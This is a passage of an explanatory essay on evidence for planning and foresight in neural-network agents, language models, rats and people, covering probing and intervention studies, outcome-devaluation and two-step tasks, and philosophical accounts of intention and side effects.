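Sokoban boards are small, and the DRC's grid-shaped memory suits them unusually well. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero is a harder case. It normally combines a neural network with a tree search, but the network can also choose moves alone, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies how it does so.

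The network processes the board in layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues gave it puzzles with one clearly best line of play and looked for information about the player's next move but one. They found three kinds of evidence:

- They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original. Copying the square where the later move would end made an unusually large difference to whether the network preferred the right first move.
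- Some attention heads, which are components that move information between squares, carried information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. Cutting a single connection of this kind had an outsized effect on the network's choice.
- A simple probe could predict the player's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

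The first two are interventions, so they show that the network uses this information in these positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the result to board states up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers alternative lines, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

Leela's network is trained to match the moves that a tree search examined most often, so it has had to imitate a planner. Something like planning is therefore less surprising in Leela's network than in the Sokoban agent, which learned to look ahead from reward alone.

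Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. They applied its final, move-choosing stage to the activations at each layer to see which move it would have chosen had it stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles. About 46% of them end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves.

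The network was still looking ahead in these puzzles. When the researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on them, they could still decode the later moves, and these moves still affected the probability of the right first move, though somewhat less. The network also estimates the chance of winning, and in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose.

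Most of the right moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they steered the network's activations away from this preference, the right move came back in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The network does use its look-ahead in these puzzles, which raises the probability of the right move, but a habit outweighs it. Similarly, a nervous driver may see that she has time to pull out and still wait. The condition that plans influence action is therefore a matter of degree, and an agent that acts on its predictions in most positions may fail to do so in exactly the unusual ones where they would help most.

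### Predicting agents from their plans

If an agent acts on its plans, then anyone who can read the plans should be able to predict what it will do. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this on Sokoban with four kinds of agent. They trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

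For MuZero, accuracy was 40% when the predictor saw only the board and the current action. It rose to 87% when the predictor also saw the rollout that MuZero had examined most often in its search. MuZero searches again before every move and could change course each time, but its later searches mostly led to the moves that the earlier one had predicted.

The results for agents without explicit plans are harder to interpret. Access to hidden activations improved the predictions only moderately, both for a DRC agent and for IMPALA, a model-free agent that shows no sign of planning. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The second explanation is enough to account for the IMPALA result, so the DRC result alone would be very weak evidence of planning. The interventions of Bush and colleagues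 provide stronger evidence.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help at all, probably because the blue square had no effect on reward and the agents ignored it. An agent can apparently encode its destination without encoding everything that will happen on the way.

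### Planning in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its basic training rewards it for predicting the next one. Whether it also prepares for later words is a version of the same question. Even if a probe can read a later word from the model's activations, the model may not have prepared for that word, because activations that help with the next word may also happen to be useful for later ones. In 2024 Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine tried to separate these two possibilities and found mostly accidental usefulness in ordinary language models, with more signs of preparation in larger ones.

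The best-known evidence of planning comes from rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features representing possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line with a different rhyme. When they activated features for another word, the model often wrote a line that led up to that word.

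This shows that a word the model hasn't reached yet can shape the words that come before it. It is weaker evidence of evaluation, because several candidate rhymes were active at once but the experiment doesn't show that the model compared the lines they would lead to. Taufeeque and colleagues add that such explanations hold only for the prompt studied, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to any board.

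Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for similar plans in a family of openly available models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They counted a model as planning if an internal state caused it to produce a particular later word and also shaped the text before that word. For example, a model may choose "an" over "a" because it is about to write "accountant". This ability grew with model size, but when writing couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead, although they often identified a rhyme early. Their definition of planning doesn't require the model to evaluate anything.

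### Values that a language model encodes and doesn't follow

Language models now also serve as agents that choose actions over many steps. Luo, Pan and colleagues studied why such agents often get stuck in loops in *Represented but Not Used* (2026). They tested three models on a small grid with hidden obstacles and on a simulated shopping website. In the grid, the agent saw only the four neighbouring squares but kept a record of what it had seen. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached the goal on 12.64% of maps and got into a loop on 81.2%.

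Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to read the value of each possible move from the models' activations. In the grid, this was the remaining distance to the goal, given the obstacles seen so far. They then checked whether the probe and the agent picked the best move:

| Model, in the grid | Both right | Probe right, agent wrong | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
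| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% |

In about 40% to 44% of cases on the shopping site, the probe read the better action from the model before the agent took a worse one.

Luo and colleagues say in their title that the models represent these values, but "encoded" would be safer unless the models also use them. The evidence that the models computed the values themselves is also incomplete. The study mainly compared its probes with simple rules, such as preferring the move that ends the fewest squares from the goal, ignoring obstacles. The probes did better than this rule where the agent had to go around an obstacle. But the models also encode the map very accurately, so a probe trained on the correct distances might have learned to calculate them from the map. A probe trained on the raw map, like the raw-board probes for Sokoban, would be a better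 control.

Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe reads as "higher value" had little consistent effect on the agents' choices. Luo and colleagues then measured how activations naturally differ when one action is better than another, and pushing the models' later layers in that direction did change their choices. When the probe picked the better action and this second method steered the model towards it, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on 100 grid maps rose from 14% to 30%. On the shopping site, Qwen2.5-32B's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Some value-related differences in the models' activations therefore affect their actions, but the values that a probe can read don't reliably do so.

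### Agents that fail to use a simulator

An agent might also fail to use predictions it is given. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models the option of trying an action in a simulator before taking it. In tasks such as Sokoban and navigation, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

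Most of the agents did slightly worse with the simulator. Llama-4-Maverick used it at least once in almost every task, and its average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks, and its average rose only from 47% to 48%. Requiring the agents to simulate before acting made them do even worse, and frequent use was associated with failure. The agents often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress.

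A program that searched with the same simulator could solve many of these puzzles, so the agents' failures don't show that simulation is useless. The agents had trouble deciding what to simulate and what to do with the result. Qian and colleagues note that agents often used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made and rarely to compare several options. In terms of the three conditions, the agents had accurate predictions but usually didn't use them to evaluate competing plans.

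The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Luo and colleagues also asked for a single action at each step, which may not be how a model performs best. There are hints that more capable models do better with a simulator. GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 14% at Sokoban, and from 77% to 89% at crossing a frozen lake without falling in. The findings are good evidence that an agent can have information about outcomes and fail to act on it, but they don't show how often this happens in the newest agents.

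### Sequences that run ahead in rats

Neuroscientists were decoding possible futures from rats' brain activity more than a decade before anyone probed the Sokoban agent. An experimenter can work out where a rat is by recording many of its place cells, which are hippocampal cells that respond to particular places. The decoded position sometimes runs ahead of the animal. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when rats paused at a choice point in a maze, the decoded position swept down one arm and then the other.

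In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded place cells in rats as they searched for a drink in an open arena with 36 wells, one of which served as "home" for the day. Just before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from where it was to the home well, and the rat tended to take a similar path. This happened even when the rat had never run from that starting point to that goal, so the sequence wasn't simply a replay of an earlier trip.

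This is good evidence that rats form something like a plan, but it is less clear that they evaluate it. Matthijs van der Meer and Redish reported in 2009 that some cells in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, fire both when a rat receives a reward and when it pauses at a choice point. We would expect this if the rat's brain were evaluating the places ahead. But the cells might instead be responding to the choice point itself, which the rat has learned to associate with reward.

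Other results make it harder to treat the sequences as plans. Alyssa Carey, Youki Tanaka and van der Meer (2019) used a maze similar to the forked one, with food on one side and water on the other. Hungry rats mostly chose food and thirsty rats mostly chose water, but the rapid sequences in their hippocampus favoured the side they wanted less. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that such sequences reflected places where rats had been rewarded before, and didn't predict the next choice. The sequences may partly keep memories of neglected places from fading. The slower sweeps that Johnson and Redish saw are a different kind of activity, so these findings don't necessarily apply to them.

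There is some evidence that the rapid sequences matter for behaviour. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues used electrical pulses to cut short the bursts of activity in which these sequences occur. The rats then made more mistakes when they had to remember where they had just been in order to choose the next arm, but not when they only had to return to the centre. This intervention was much cruder than the ones in Sokoban because it removed every sequence in a burst, whatever its direction. The rats may also have lost a memory of the past that they needed.

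Nick Robinson and colleagues came closer to a targeted test in 2020, with mice running through a virtual corridor. When they used light to activate the place cells for the rewarded spot, the mice began to lick as if they had arrived there. But this probably changed where the mice thought they were, rather than where they expected to go. None of these experiments replaced a sequence towards one well with a sequence towards another to see whether the rat ran to the second, which would be the equivalent of the Sokoban test. Across the three conditions, the evidence in rats is strong for forming plans, suggestive for evaluating them and incomplete for acting on them. The case for the Sokoban agent is better documented, largely because researchers can read and rewrite any number in its memory.

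## Behavioural tests that separate foresight from habit

Psychologists can also study what guides a rat's behaviour without touching its brain. After training the rat, they change something in its world so that the trained action becomes a mistake, then see whether the rat still does it. A rat that acts on what it expects to happen should change its behaviour at once, while one acting from habit should carry on until repeated disappointments weaken the habit. The same kind of test works on artificial agents, even if nobody knows how to read their internal activations.

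### Knowing what an action causes and wanting the outcome

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for goal-directed action. The animal must know what its action causes, and it must currently want that outcome. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates the idea as a requirement that the action come from a rational interaction between that knowledge and that desire. A thirsty man who turns on a tap meets both criteria if he would leave it alone after drinking a litre of water, and would also leave it alone after learning that the supply was off.

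The standard test is outcome devaluation. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. Then, with the lever out of reach, they made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones. When the lever came back, the rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

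The rats became ill when there was no lever, so none had ever pressed it and then become ill. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't learn about the bad pellets by pressing. A rat that pressed less must have combined two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this pellet, and that this pellet is now bad. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version with two levers that earn different foods, only one of which the experimenter devalues. A general loss of appetite would reduce pressing on both levers, so a preference for the lever that earns the other food is clearer evidence that the rat combined the two facts.

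Long training can remove this flexibility. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 pellets in training, but kept pressing if they had earned 500. Many researchers interpret this as a shift from model-based to model-free control. The effect seems hard to produce in people, since Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent accounts trace habits to repetition rather than stored values. An action would then become more habitual each time the animal performed it, even if it brought little reward. An agent with a value table stops after a few unrewarded runs, but a habit built by repetition could last much longer. A rat that fails a devaluation test might have either kind of habit. Failing also doesn't show that the rat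 lacks foresight in general, because it would probably have passed earlier in its training.

Heyes and Dickinson give an example of how the test can wrongly suggest a habit. Hungry rats learn to work for sugar water, and the experimenter then makes them thirsty instead, expecting them to want it more. Their behaviour doesn't change unless they have previously had sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Apparently a rat has to learn how good sugar water is when it's thirsty before it can act on that value. A planning agent would fail the test in the same way if its model had no chance to learn about the changed reward.

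It is harder to test whether an animal knows what its action causes. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved in the same direction as they did, twice as fast. Walking towards the bowl drove it away, and walking away brought it closer. The chicks mostly kept chasing it. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to keep them believing that approaching food works.

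Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon. The bird had learned that a light came before food, and it pecked at the light. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The pecking gradually stopped, so food began to follow the light again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but instead it restored the pecking. This is a good argument that the pigeon's pecking depended on the link between light and food, though it is less direct evidence about the chicks.

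An ordinary model-free agent would easily learn the chicks' task, because it has no inborn tendency to approach food and temporal-difference learning would soon give walking away a higher value. So with enough practice, an agent can adapt to what its actions cause without predicting a particular outcome. To show that an agent does make such a prediction, an experimenter has to change the consequences in a different setting and then look at the agent's first choice.

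### Two changes to the maze

In the original maze, Left leads to A and then to food at C, and Right leads to B and then to water at D. Suppose the experimenter makes the food worthless. She starts the agent at A for several runs, so that it learns this without passing the fork, and then returns it to S. Psychologists call this reward revaluation.

The value table now has an accurate estimate for A, but its entries for the fork are still 9 and 5.4, so the agent using it turns left. An agent with a successor representation (the table of expected visits) multiplies its entry of 0.9 for C by the new reward of 0, gets a value of 0 for Left, and turns right. A planner predicts that Left leads through A to a reward of 0 and also turns right.

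Only the first turn separates these agents. With a step size of 0.5, the value of Left at the fork falls from 9 to about 4.5 when the agent with the value table reaches A. This is below 5.4, so the agent will turn right on its next run. An experimenter who averaged over 20 runs would barely notice that it had failed on the first.

For the other test, the food is worth 10 again, but the paths have changed so that A leads to D and B leads to C. The experimenter starts the agent at A on some runs and at B on others, and again keeps it away from the fork. This is transition revaluation. The value table's entries for the fork are unchanged. So are the successor representation's, because the agent hasn't travelled from S since the change, and it still expects to reach C after turning left. Only the planner combines the old step from S to B with the new step from B to C:

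Q(S, Left) = 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

Q(S, Right) = 0.9 × 10 = 9

| Agent | Food at C becomes worthless | A now leads to D, and B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Value table | Left (9 against 5.4) | Left (9 against 5.4) |
| Successor representation | Right (0 against 5.4) | Left (9 against 5.4) |
| Planner | Right (0 against 5.4) | Right (5.4 against 9) |
| Dreamer, before further imagined training | Left | Left |
| Dreamer, after further imagined training | Right | Right |

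The Dreamer rows are predictions based on its policy, which acts without a rollout and changes only with practice. But Dreamer can practise on imagined runs that start from its recorded memories of the fork, so it should be able to change its turn without going back there. An agent with only a value table can't do this.

Passing a devaluation test shows that an animal has linked an action to a particular outcome and acts on what that outcome is worth now. It doesn't show that the animal simulates outcomes, because the successor representation passes the test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats without simulating them. Passing is enough evidence of foresight if foresight requires only learned prediction. Transition revaluation is a more relevant test for anyone who thinks foresight requires simulation.

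### How people do

Researchers give people much the same tests with pictures. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version in which participants see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting pictures, and either swap should reverse their preference.

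In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found in two studies that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences. The successor representation predicts this difference, whereas a pure value table would adjust to neither change and a perfect planner would adjust to both. People still adjusted somewhat to changed sequences, so they may combine stored predictions with some planning.

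A planner could also produce this difference if it learned about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner as one alternative, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the maze, one disappointing meal would lower this planner's estimate of the food from 10 to 1, and it would turn right. After the paths changed, one visit to each side would raise its probability that A leads to D to only 30%. It would value Left at 7.92 and Right at 6.48, so it would wrongly turn left even though it looks ahead correctly. After a second visit to each side, it would value Right slightly more than Left, at 7.24 compared with 7.16. So before concluding that a person or an agent doesn't plan, experimenters should check that it has learned the new transitions.

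### How large agents do

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced Local Change Adaptation, a version of reward revaluation for artificial agents. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified it in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). The agent first learns a task with two end points, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. The larger reward then drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that end point, which it can't leave without ending the run. To pass, the agent has to switch to heading for the other end point from everywhere outside that zone.

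Wan and colleagues found that DreamerV2 and PlaNet, an earlier agent that plans before each action, both adapted poorly when controlling a simulated robot arm from camera images. By the reasoning behind the table, DreamerV2 should have passed, because the agent can train in the zone for a long time and so has plenty of opportunity to practise in imagination.

The agents seem to have failed because of what their models had learned. They train their world models on a store of past experience, much of which is out of date after the change. Emptying the store wouldn't solve the problem, because a neural network that trains only on new data tends to forget the rest of the environment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) deletes only the old experience that resembles the new, and DreamerV2 then adapted. DreamerV2 could therefore use an updated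 model, but its original training had kept the model from updating, so its failure was more like that of the rats that had never had sugar water while thirsty.

MuZero has a different weakness. *The LoCA Regret* found that MuZero did far better than a model-free method but still fell well short of ideal model-based behaviour in a task where a car has to get out of a valley. Wan and colleagues suspect this is partly because MuZero updates its values only for situations it visits. If the food were ten steps from the fork and the search looked only five steps ahead, the search would end at a place whose stored value dated from before the change. An agent can therefore simulate outcomes before every move and still fail a devaluation test.

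Wan and colleagues also compared three simple planners in a small grid. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted to the change. Another updated only the value of its current location. The third predicted two steps ahead as if its behaviour would stay the same, a problem it shares with the successor representation. These two planners mostly wandered back and forth and got nothing, while a model-free agent kept going to the old end point and collecting its reward of 1. A test of foresight based on reward alone would therefore have ranked the model-free agent above them.

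### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives one informative choice per animal, because the animal then learns from the outcome of that choice. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that repeats the test on almost every trial (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). A simplified version has two options, X and Y, and two rooms, green and blue. X leads to the green room 70% of the time and to the blue room otherwise, while Y does the reverse. Each room's probability of paying money changes slowly.

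Suppose a player chooses X, unexpectedly arrives in the blue room and wins. A model-free learner credits the option it chose, so it becomes more likely to choose X again. A planner concludes that the blue room is now better and switches to Y, which is the usual way there. If every value starts at 0.5 and the win raises the relevant one to 0.75, the two learners calculate:

| Learner | Value of X | Value of Y |
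|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Planner | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 | 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675 |

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each, and in each trial people made a second choice between two options in the room they reached. Wins made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect also depended on whether they had reached the room by the usual route, as planning predicts. In the model that fitted best, the typical weighting was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Activity in the ventral striatum reflected a similar mixture, although researchers had expected it to follow the temporal-difference error alone.

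In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues reported that a network trained by a model-free method could show the planner's pattern. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that they trained a recurrent network on many tasks with a shared structure, slowly changing its weights to increase reward. When the network then faced a new task of the same kind, its weights stayed fixed but its internal activity changed after each choice and outcome, so training had in effect created a second learning procedure inside the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) says that the slow learning shapes this activity so that the activity alone can produce fast learning.

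An earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), used a version of the two-step task modified so that planning would earn more reward. In the original task, planning earns almost nothing extra. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won on 55.7% of trials and the best simple model-free agent on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds no advantage for planning. Training a network only on reward in the original task would therefore do little to favour planning.

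In a task where planning does pay, training favours any network that switches to Y after winning in the blue room, however it manages to do so. It might keep track of which room is better and look up which option leads there. But Akam and colleagues show that a much simpler agent can produce nearly the same behaviour. It treats the last room and outcome as a cue and learns which option does best after each cue. In the simplified task, this comes to four rules:

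- After a win in the green room, choose X.
- After a loss in the green room, choose Y.
- After a win in the blue room, choose Y.
- After a loss in the blue room, choose X.

If the agent chooses X, arrives in the blue room and wins, it switches to Y, as the planner does. None of the rules involves predicting which room comes next. An agent with enough memory to store the last room and outcome could learn all four rules by model-free learning, so the choices of Wang's network can't by themselves show that it plans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) claims that an agent needs an internal representation of the transitions to perform the two-step task. That seems too strong, because four rules can produce the usual evidence for such a representation.

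Akam and colleagues also found a subtler problem. They simplified the task by making the usual route more reliable (80% instead of 70%), removing the choice inside each room and having the better room alternate in blocks. Even a plain model-free agent then showed the planner's pattern in the standard analysis, although its learning ignored which route it had taken. The pattern arose because the agent tended to have a strong preference for the better option already on trials that ended in a win by the usual route or a loss by the unusual one, so it was more likely to repeat its choice afterwards. Adding this preference to the analysis removes the problem, but doesn't detect the four rules.

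Occasionally reversing the transitions in a task separates foresight from habit. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* introduces a task in which the usual and unusual routes sometimes swap. After a swap, a habit such as "after a win in the blue room, choose Y" leads to the wrong room, while a planner that has noticed the change can still choose correctly. A recurrent network might learn rules that also depend on where each option has recently led. But it would then be keeping an updated record of where its actions lead and using it to choose, which is most of what people mean by a world model.

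*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022; also published as *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*) combines this test with an intervention. The task signals each reversal. The agent consists of two recurrent networks, and training pushes one to stay as simple as possible. When the researchers disabled the more complex network, the agent's choices shifted away from the planner's pattern. This is better evidence than the choices alone because it shows that the pattern depends on the more complex network, though it doesn't show that this network runs simulations.

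The same distinction between a training method and the agent it produces comes up in discussions of AI safety. The essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* links that field's idea of goal-directed behaviour to model-based learning, but leaves open whether the two are the same. A commenter replies that powerful model-free agents, such as the StarCraft player AlphaStar, seem goal-directed too. Wang's network supports the commenter to some extent, since a model-free training method doesn't determine what kind of agent it will produce. But habits can also make an agent seem goal-directed in a familiar game, so testing AlphaStar for foresight would require a situation where the habits it learned in training no longer gave the right answer.

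### A foraging agent with a world model

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for world models. It studies patch foraging, in which an animal has to decide when to leave a patch of food that is running out. According to the marginal value theorem, from ecology, the animal should leave when its rate of gain in the patch falls to its overall average, including travel time. It should therefore stay longer when patches are farther apart.

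In their simulation, the reward on the nth step in a patch is:

r(n) = 30 × exp(−0.01n)

The best length of stay is the one that gives the highest average reward per step, counting the steps needed to reach the next patch. This is about 24 steps when the patches are three squares apart and 40 when they are nine apart.

Fonseca and colleagues trained DreamerV2 and two model-free agents, PPO and R2D2, for 1.5 million steps. R2D2 never learned the task, so they dropped it. They tested the others on four maps with different distances between patches, 25 times each. DreamerV2 stayed in patches for about as long as the theorem predicts, though usually slightly too long, as real animals often do. PPO stayed much too long and took wandering routes between patches. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that efficient foraging comes from the ability to anticipate, not from reward maximisation alone, and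 they attribute the trained agent's adaptability entirely to its world model.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. Besides whether they had a world model, the agents differed in many ways, including the size and design of their networks and how they learned from each step of experience. Fonseca and colleagues didn't tune the settings of any agent, so PPO and R2D2 may have had unsuitable ones. To isolate the effect of the world model, they would need to compare agents that were otherwise as similar as possible, and tune each with the same effort.

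The study trained each agent only three times, which is too few to tell how often PPO would learn to forage well. The 25 tests per map don't make up for this, because they used a saved policy chosen for its highest-scoring episode in training. They therefore measure how much that policy's results vary between tests, not how much the results of training vary. The study shows that a DreamerV2 agent can come close to the theorem's predictions on these maps, but not that a model-free agent can't. In 2023, Nathan Wispinski and colleagues had already reported that model-free agents could learn to forage adaptively, and that their behaviour was close to optimal after accounting for how they discounted later rewards.

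Fonseca and colleagues also decoded DreamerV2's imagined rollouts and found images of patches losing their colour. They take these as evidence of three elements of planning: predicting what will happen where and when, assembling a plan, and adapting it flexibly. The images show that the world model had learned how patches run out, but DreamerV2 doesn't use such rollouts when it decides to leave a patch. The evidence for flexibility comes from the same four maps it had trained on. Each patch also darkened as its reward fell, so a habit of leaving at a certain shade could produce much of the same behaviour.

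A revaluation test would be more informative. After training, the researchers could place the agent in one patch and let it learn that the food there had become worthless. They could then start it in the other patch and see whether it stayed longer on its first visit, now that it had no reason to go back.

### Devaluation with an identical copy

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recommends using an identical copy of the trained agent as a control, which no animal researcher can do. The paper is about modelling psychiatric conditions, but the same control would suit a devaluation test. The experimenter would let only one copy find out that the food was worthless, then run both many times, because agents often choose partly at random. Any reliable difference between them would have to come from what the first copy had experienced.

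The copy shows that the experience changed the agent's choices, but not how. This is a particular problem for language models. If a prompt says the food has gone bad, a model may avoid it because its training text describes many people avoiding bad food. Schulz and Scheuber looked at 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this kind of extrapolation from text.

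Behavioural tests also distinguish learning from a description from learning from the consequences of one's own actions. The two can have different effects even in people. In an experiment by Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps, people came to fear a face either because they got a shock after seeing it or because someone told them they would. Both groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, only those who had felt the shock reacted.

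A fairer devaluation test for a language model would use an outcome that its training text can't have described. The agent could learn that two doors lead to different kinds of token, each with an invented name, and that both kinds earn points. In a separate task without doors, one kind would stop earning points without any announcement. The experimenter would then offer the two doors again and record the agent's first choice. If the agent avoided the door to the worthless tokens more often than its copy did, it would have combined what it knew about the door with what it had since learned about the token, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did with the lever and the pellet.

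## Whether foresight amounts to intention, and why it matters morally

Suppose that when the maze agent reaches A, it steps on a switch that turns off a lamp in another room. The planning agent has learned this, so when it runs its model at the fork, it predicts that it will get the food and that the lamp will go off. It turns left because of the food, and would do so even if there were no lamp. It foresees both outcomes but, if it intends anything, it intends only to get the food. Similarly, a woman who gets up early to catch a train may know that she will wake the dog, but she doesn't get up in order to wake it.

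*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a book chapter on intention in law, distinguishes intended effects from foreseen side effects by what counts as failure. An action has at least partly failed if an intended effect doesn't occur, but its success doesn't depend on whether a foreseen side effect occurs. If the lamp stays on, the agent's prediction was wrong but its turn still succeeded, whereas the turn failed if the food is missing.

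A predicted outcome can influence an agent's choice even if it is only a side effect that the agent does not intend. Suppose the agent loses 1 point when the lamp goes dark. Turning left is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is still more than the 5.4 for turning right. If the agent lost 4 points instead, turning left would be worth only 5 and it would turn right. The agent therefore takes the lamp into account, although it never turns left in order to put the lamp out. A researcher who altered the agent's prediction about the lamp might change which way it turns without having found anything the agent intends.

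### Intentions as commitments

Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) argues that an intention is more than a combination of desires and beliefs. People settle in advance what they will do, and then plan other things around it. A person can reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both. Intending to do both would be irrational, because a person's intentions have to fit together into a plan they could carry out.

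Bratman gives the example of a runner who intends to run a marathon and believes he will wear down his sneakers. The runner doesn't intend to wear them down, and one sign of this is that he isn't inclined to work out how to do it. By contrast, if he intends to reach the track by nine, he will work out how to get there. Bratman adds that the runner may still wear the sneakers down intentionally, for instance if they are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs. On Bratman's account, people can do something intentionally without intending to do it.

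Intentions also rule out options that conflict with them. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* recounts Bratman's example of two pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill the children and frighten the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will kill the same children. Both are also considering a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it would ruin his plan, but Strategic Bomber doesn't have to.

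Bratman's later summary, *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), describes plans as partial. They settle some questions about the future, which raises further questions about means and narrows the possible answers.

### The challenge from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymous paper for a 2026 conference, argues that reinforcement learning undermines two claims it attributes to Bratman: that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that it makes people switch from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. The paper defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. On this definition, planning is a form of deliberation, so an intention can't come before it.

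The planner in the maze compares whole routes, rather than first choosing the food and then looking for a way to reach it. The 9 for turning left reflects the two steps it takes to get to the food. If the food were seven steps away, it would be worth only 5.3 at the fork, and the agent would go for the water. Which end is worth pursuing depends on the means, so the agent selects both together. According to the paper, the same holds at finer levels of detail, as when someone chooses to get a drink and chooses how to move her arm to pick it up.

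The paper supports its account with tasks in which people's first choices depend on both the likely next stage and the rewards available there. This evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, because the four simple rules that Akam and colleagues describe produce nearly the same choices without simulation. But the objection to Bratman requires only that some agents plan this way, and MuZero does.

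The best defence of Bratman is that he and the paper are describing different things. He uses "plan" for the state of having decided, while the paper uses "planning" for the process of deciding. A woman choosing between a weekend in Lisbon and one in Rome may well consider flights, hotels and cities together. Once she has chosen Lisbon, she has to work out how to get to the airport, and she turns down a dinner invitation for that Saturday. Her original comparison doesn't explain why she has stopped considering Rome.

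Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, develops Bratman's distinction between a decision, which concludes deliberation, and an intention, which shapes what the person thinks and does afterwards. Rozeboom argues that a rational decision includes the downsides that the person foresees. His example is a father who can't both go to a job interview and pick up his child from school. If he decides to go to the interview and merely predicts that he won't pick up his child, he hasn't fully settled what to do. In the same way, the planner's decision to turn left includes leaving the lamp dark, but nothing it does afterwards is aimed at keeping the lamp off. Rozeboom thinks that Bratman never adequately explained why people come to intend only part of what they decide.

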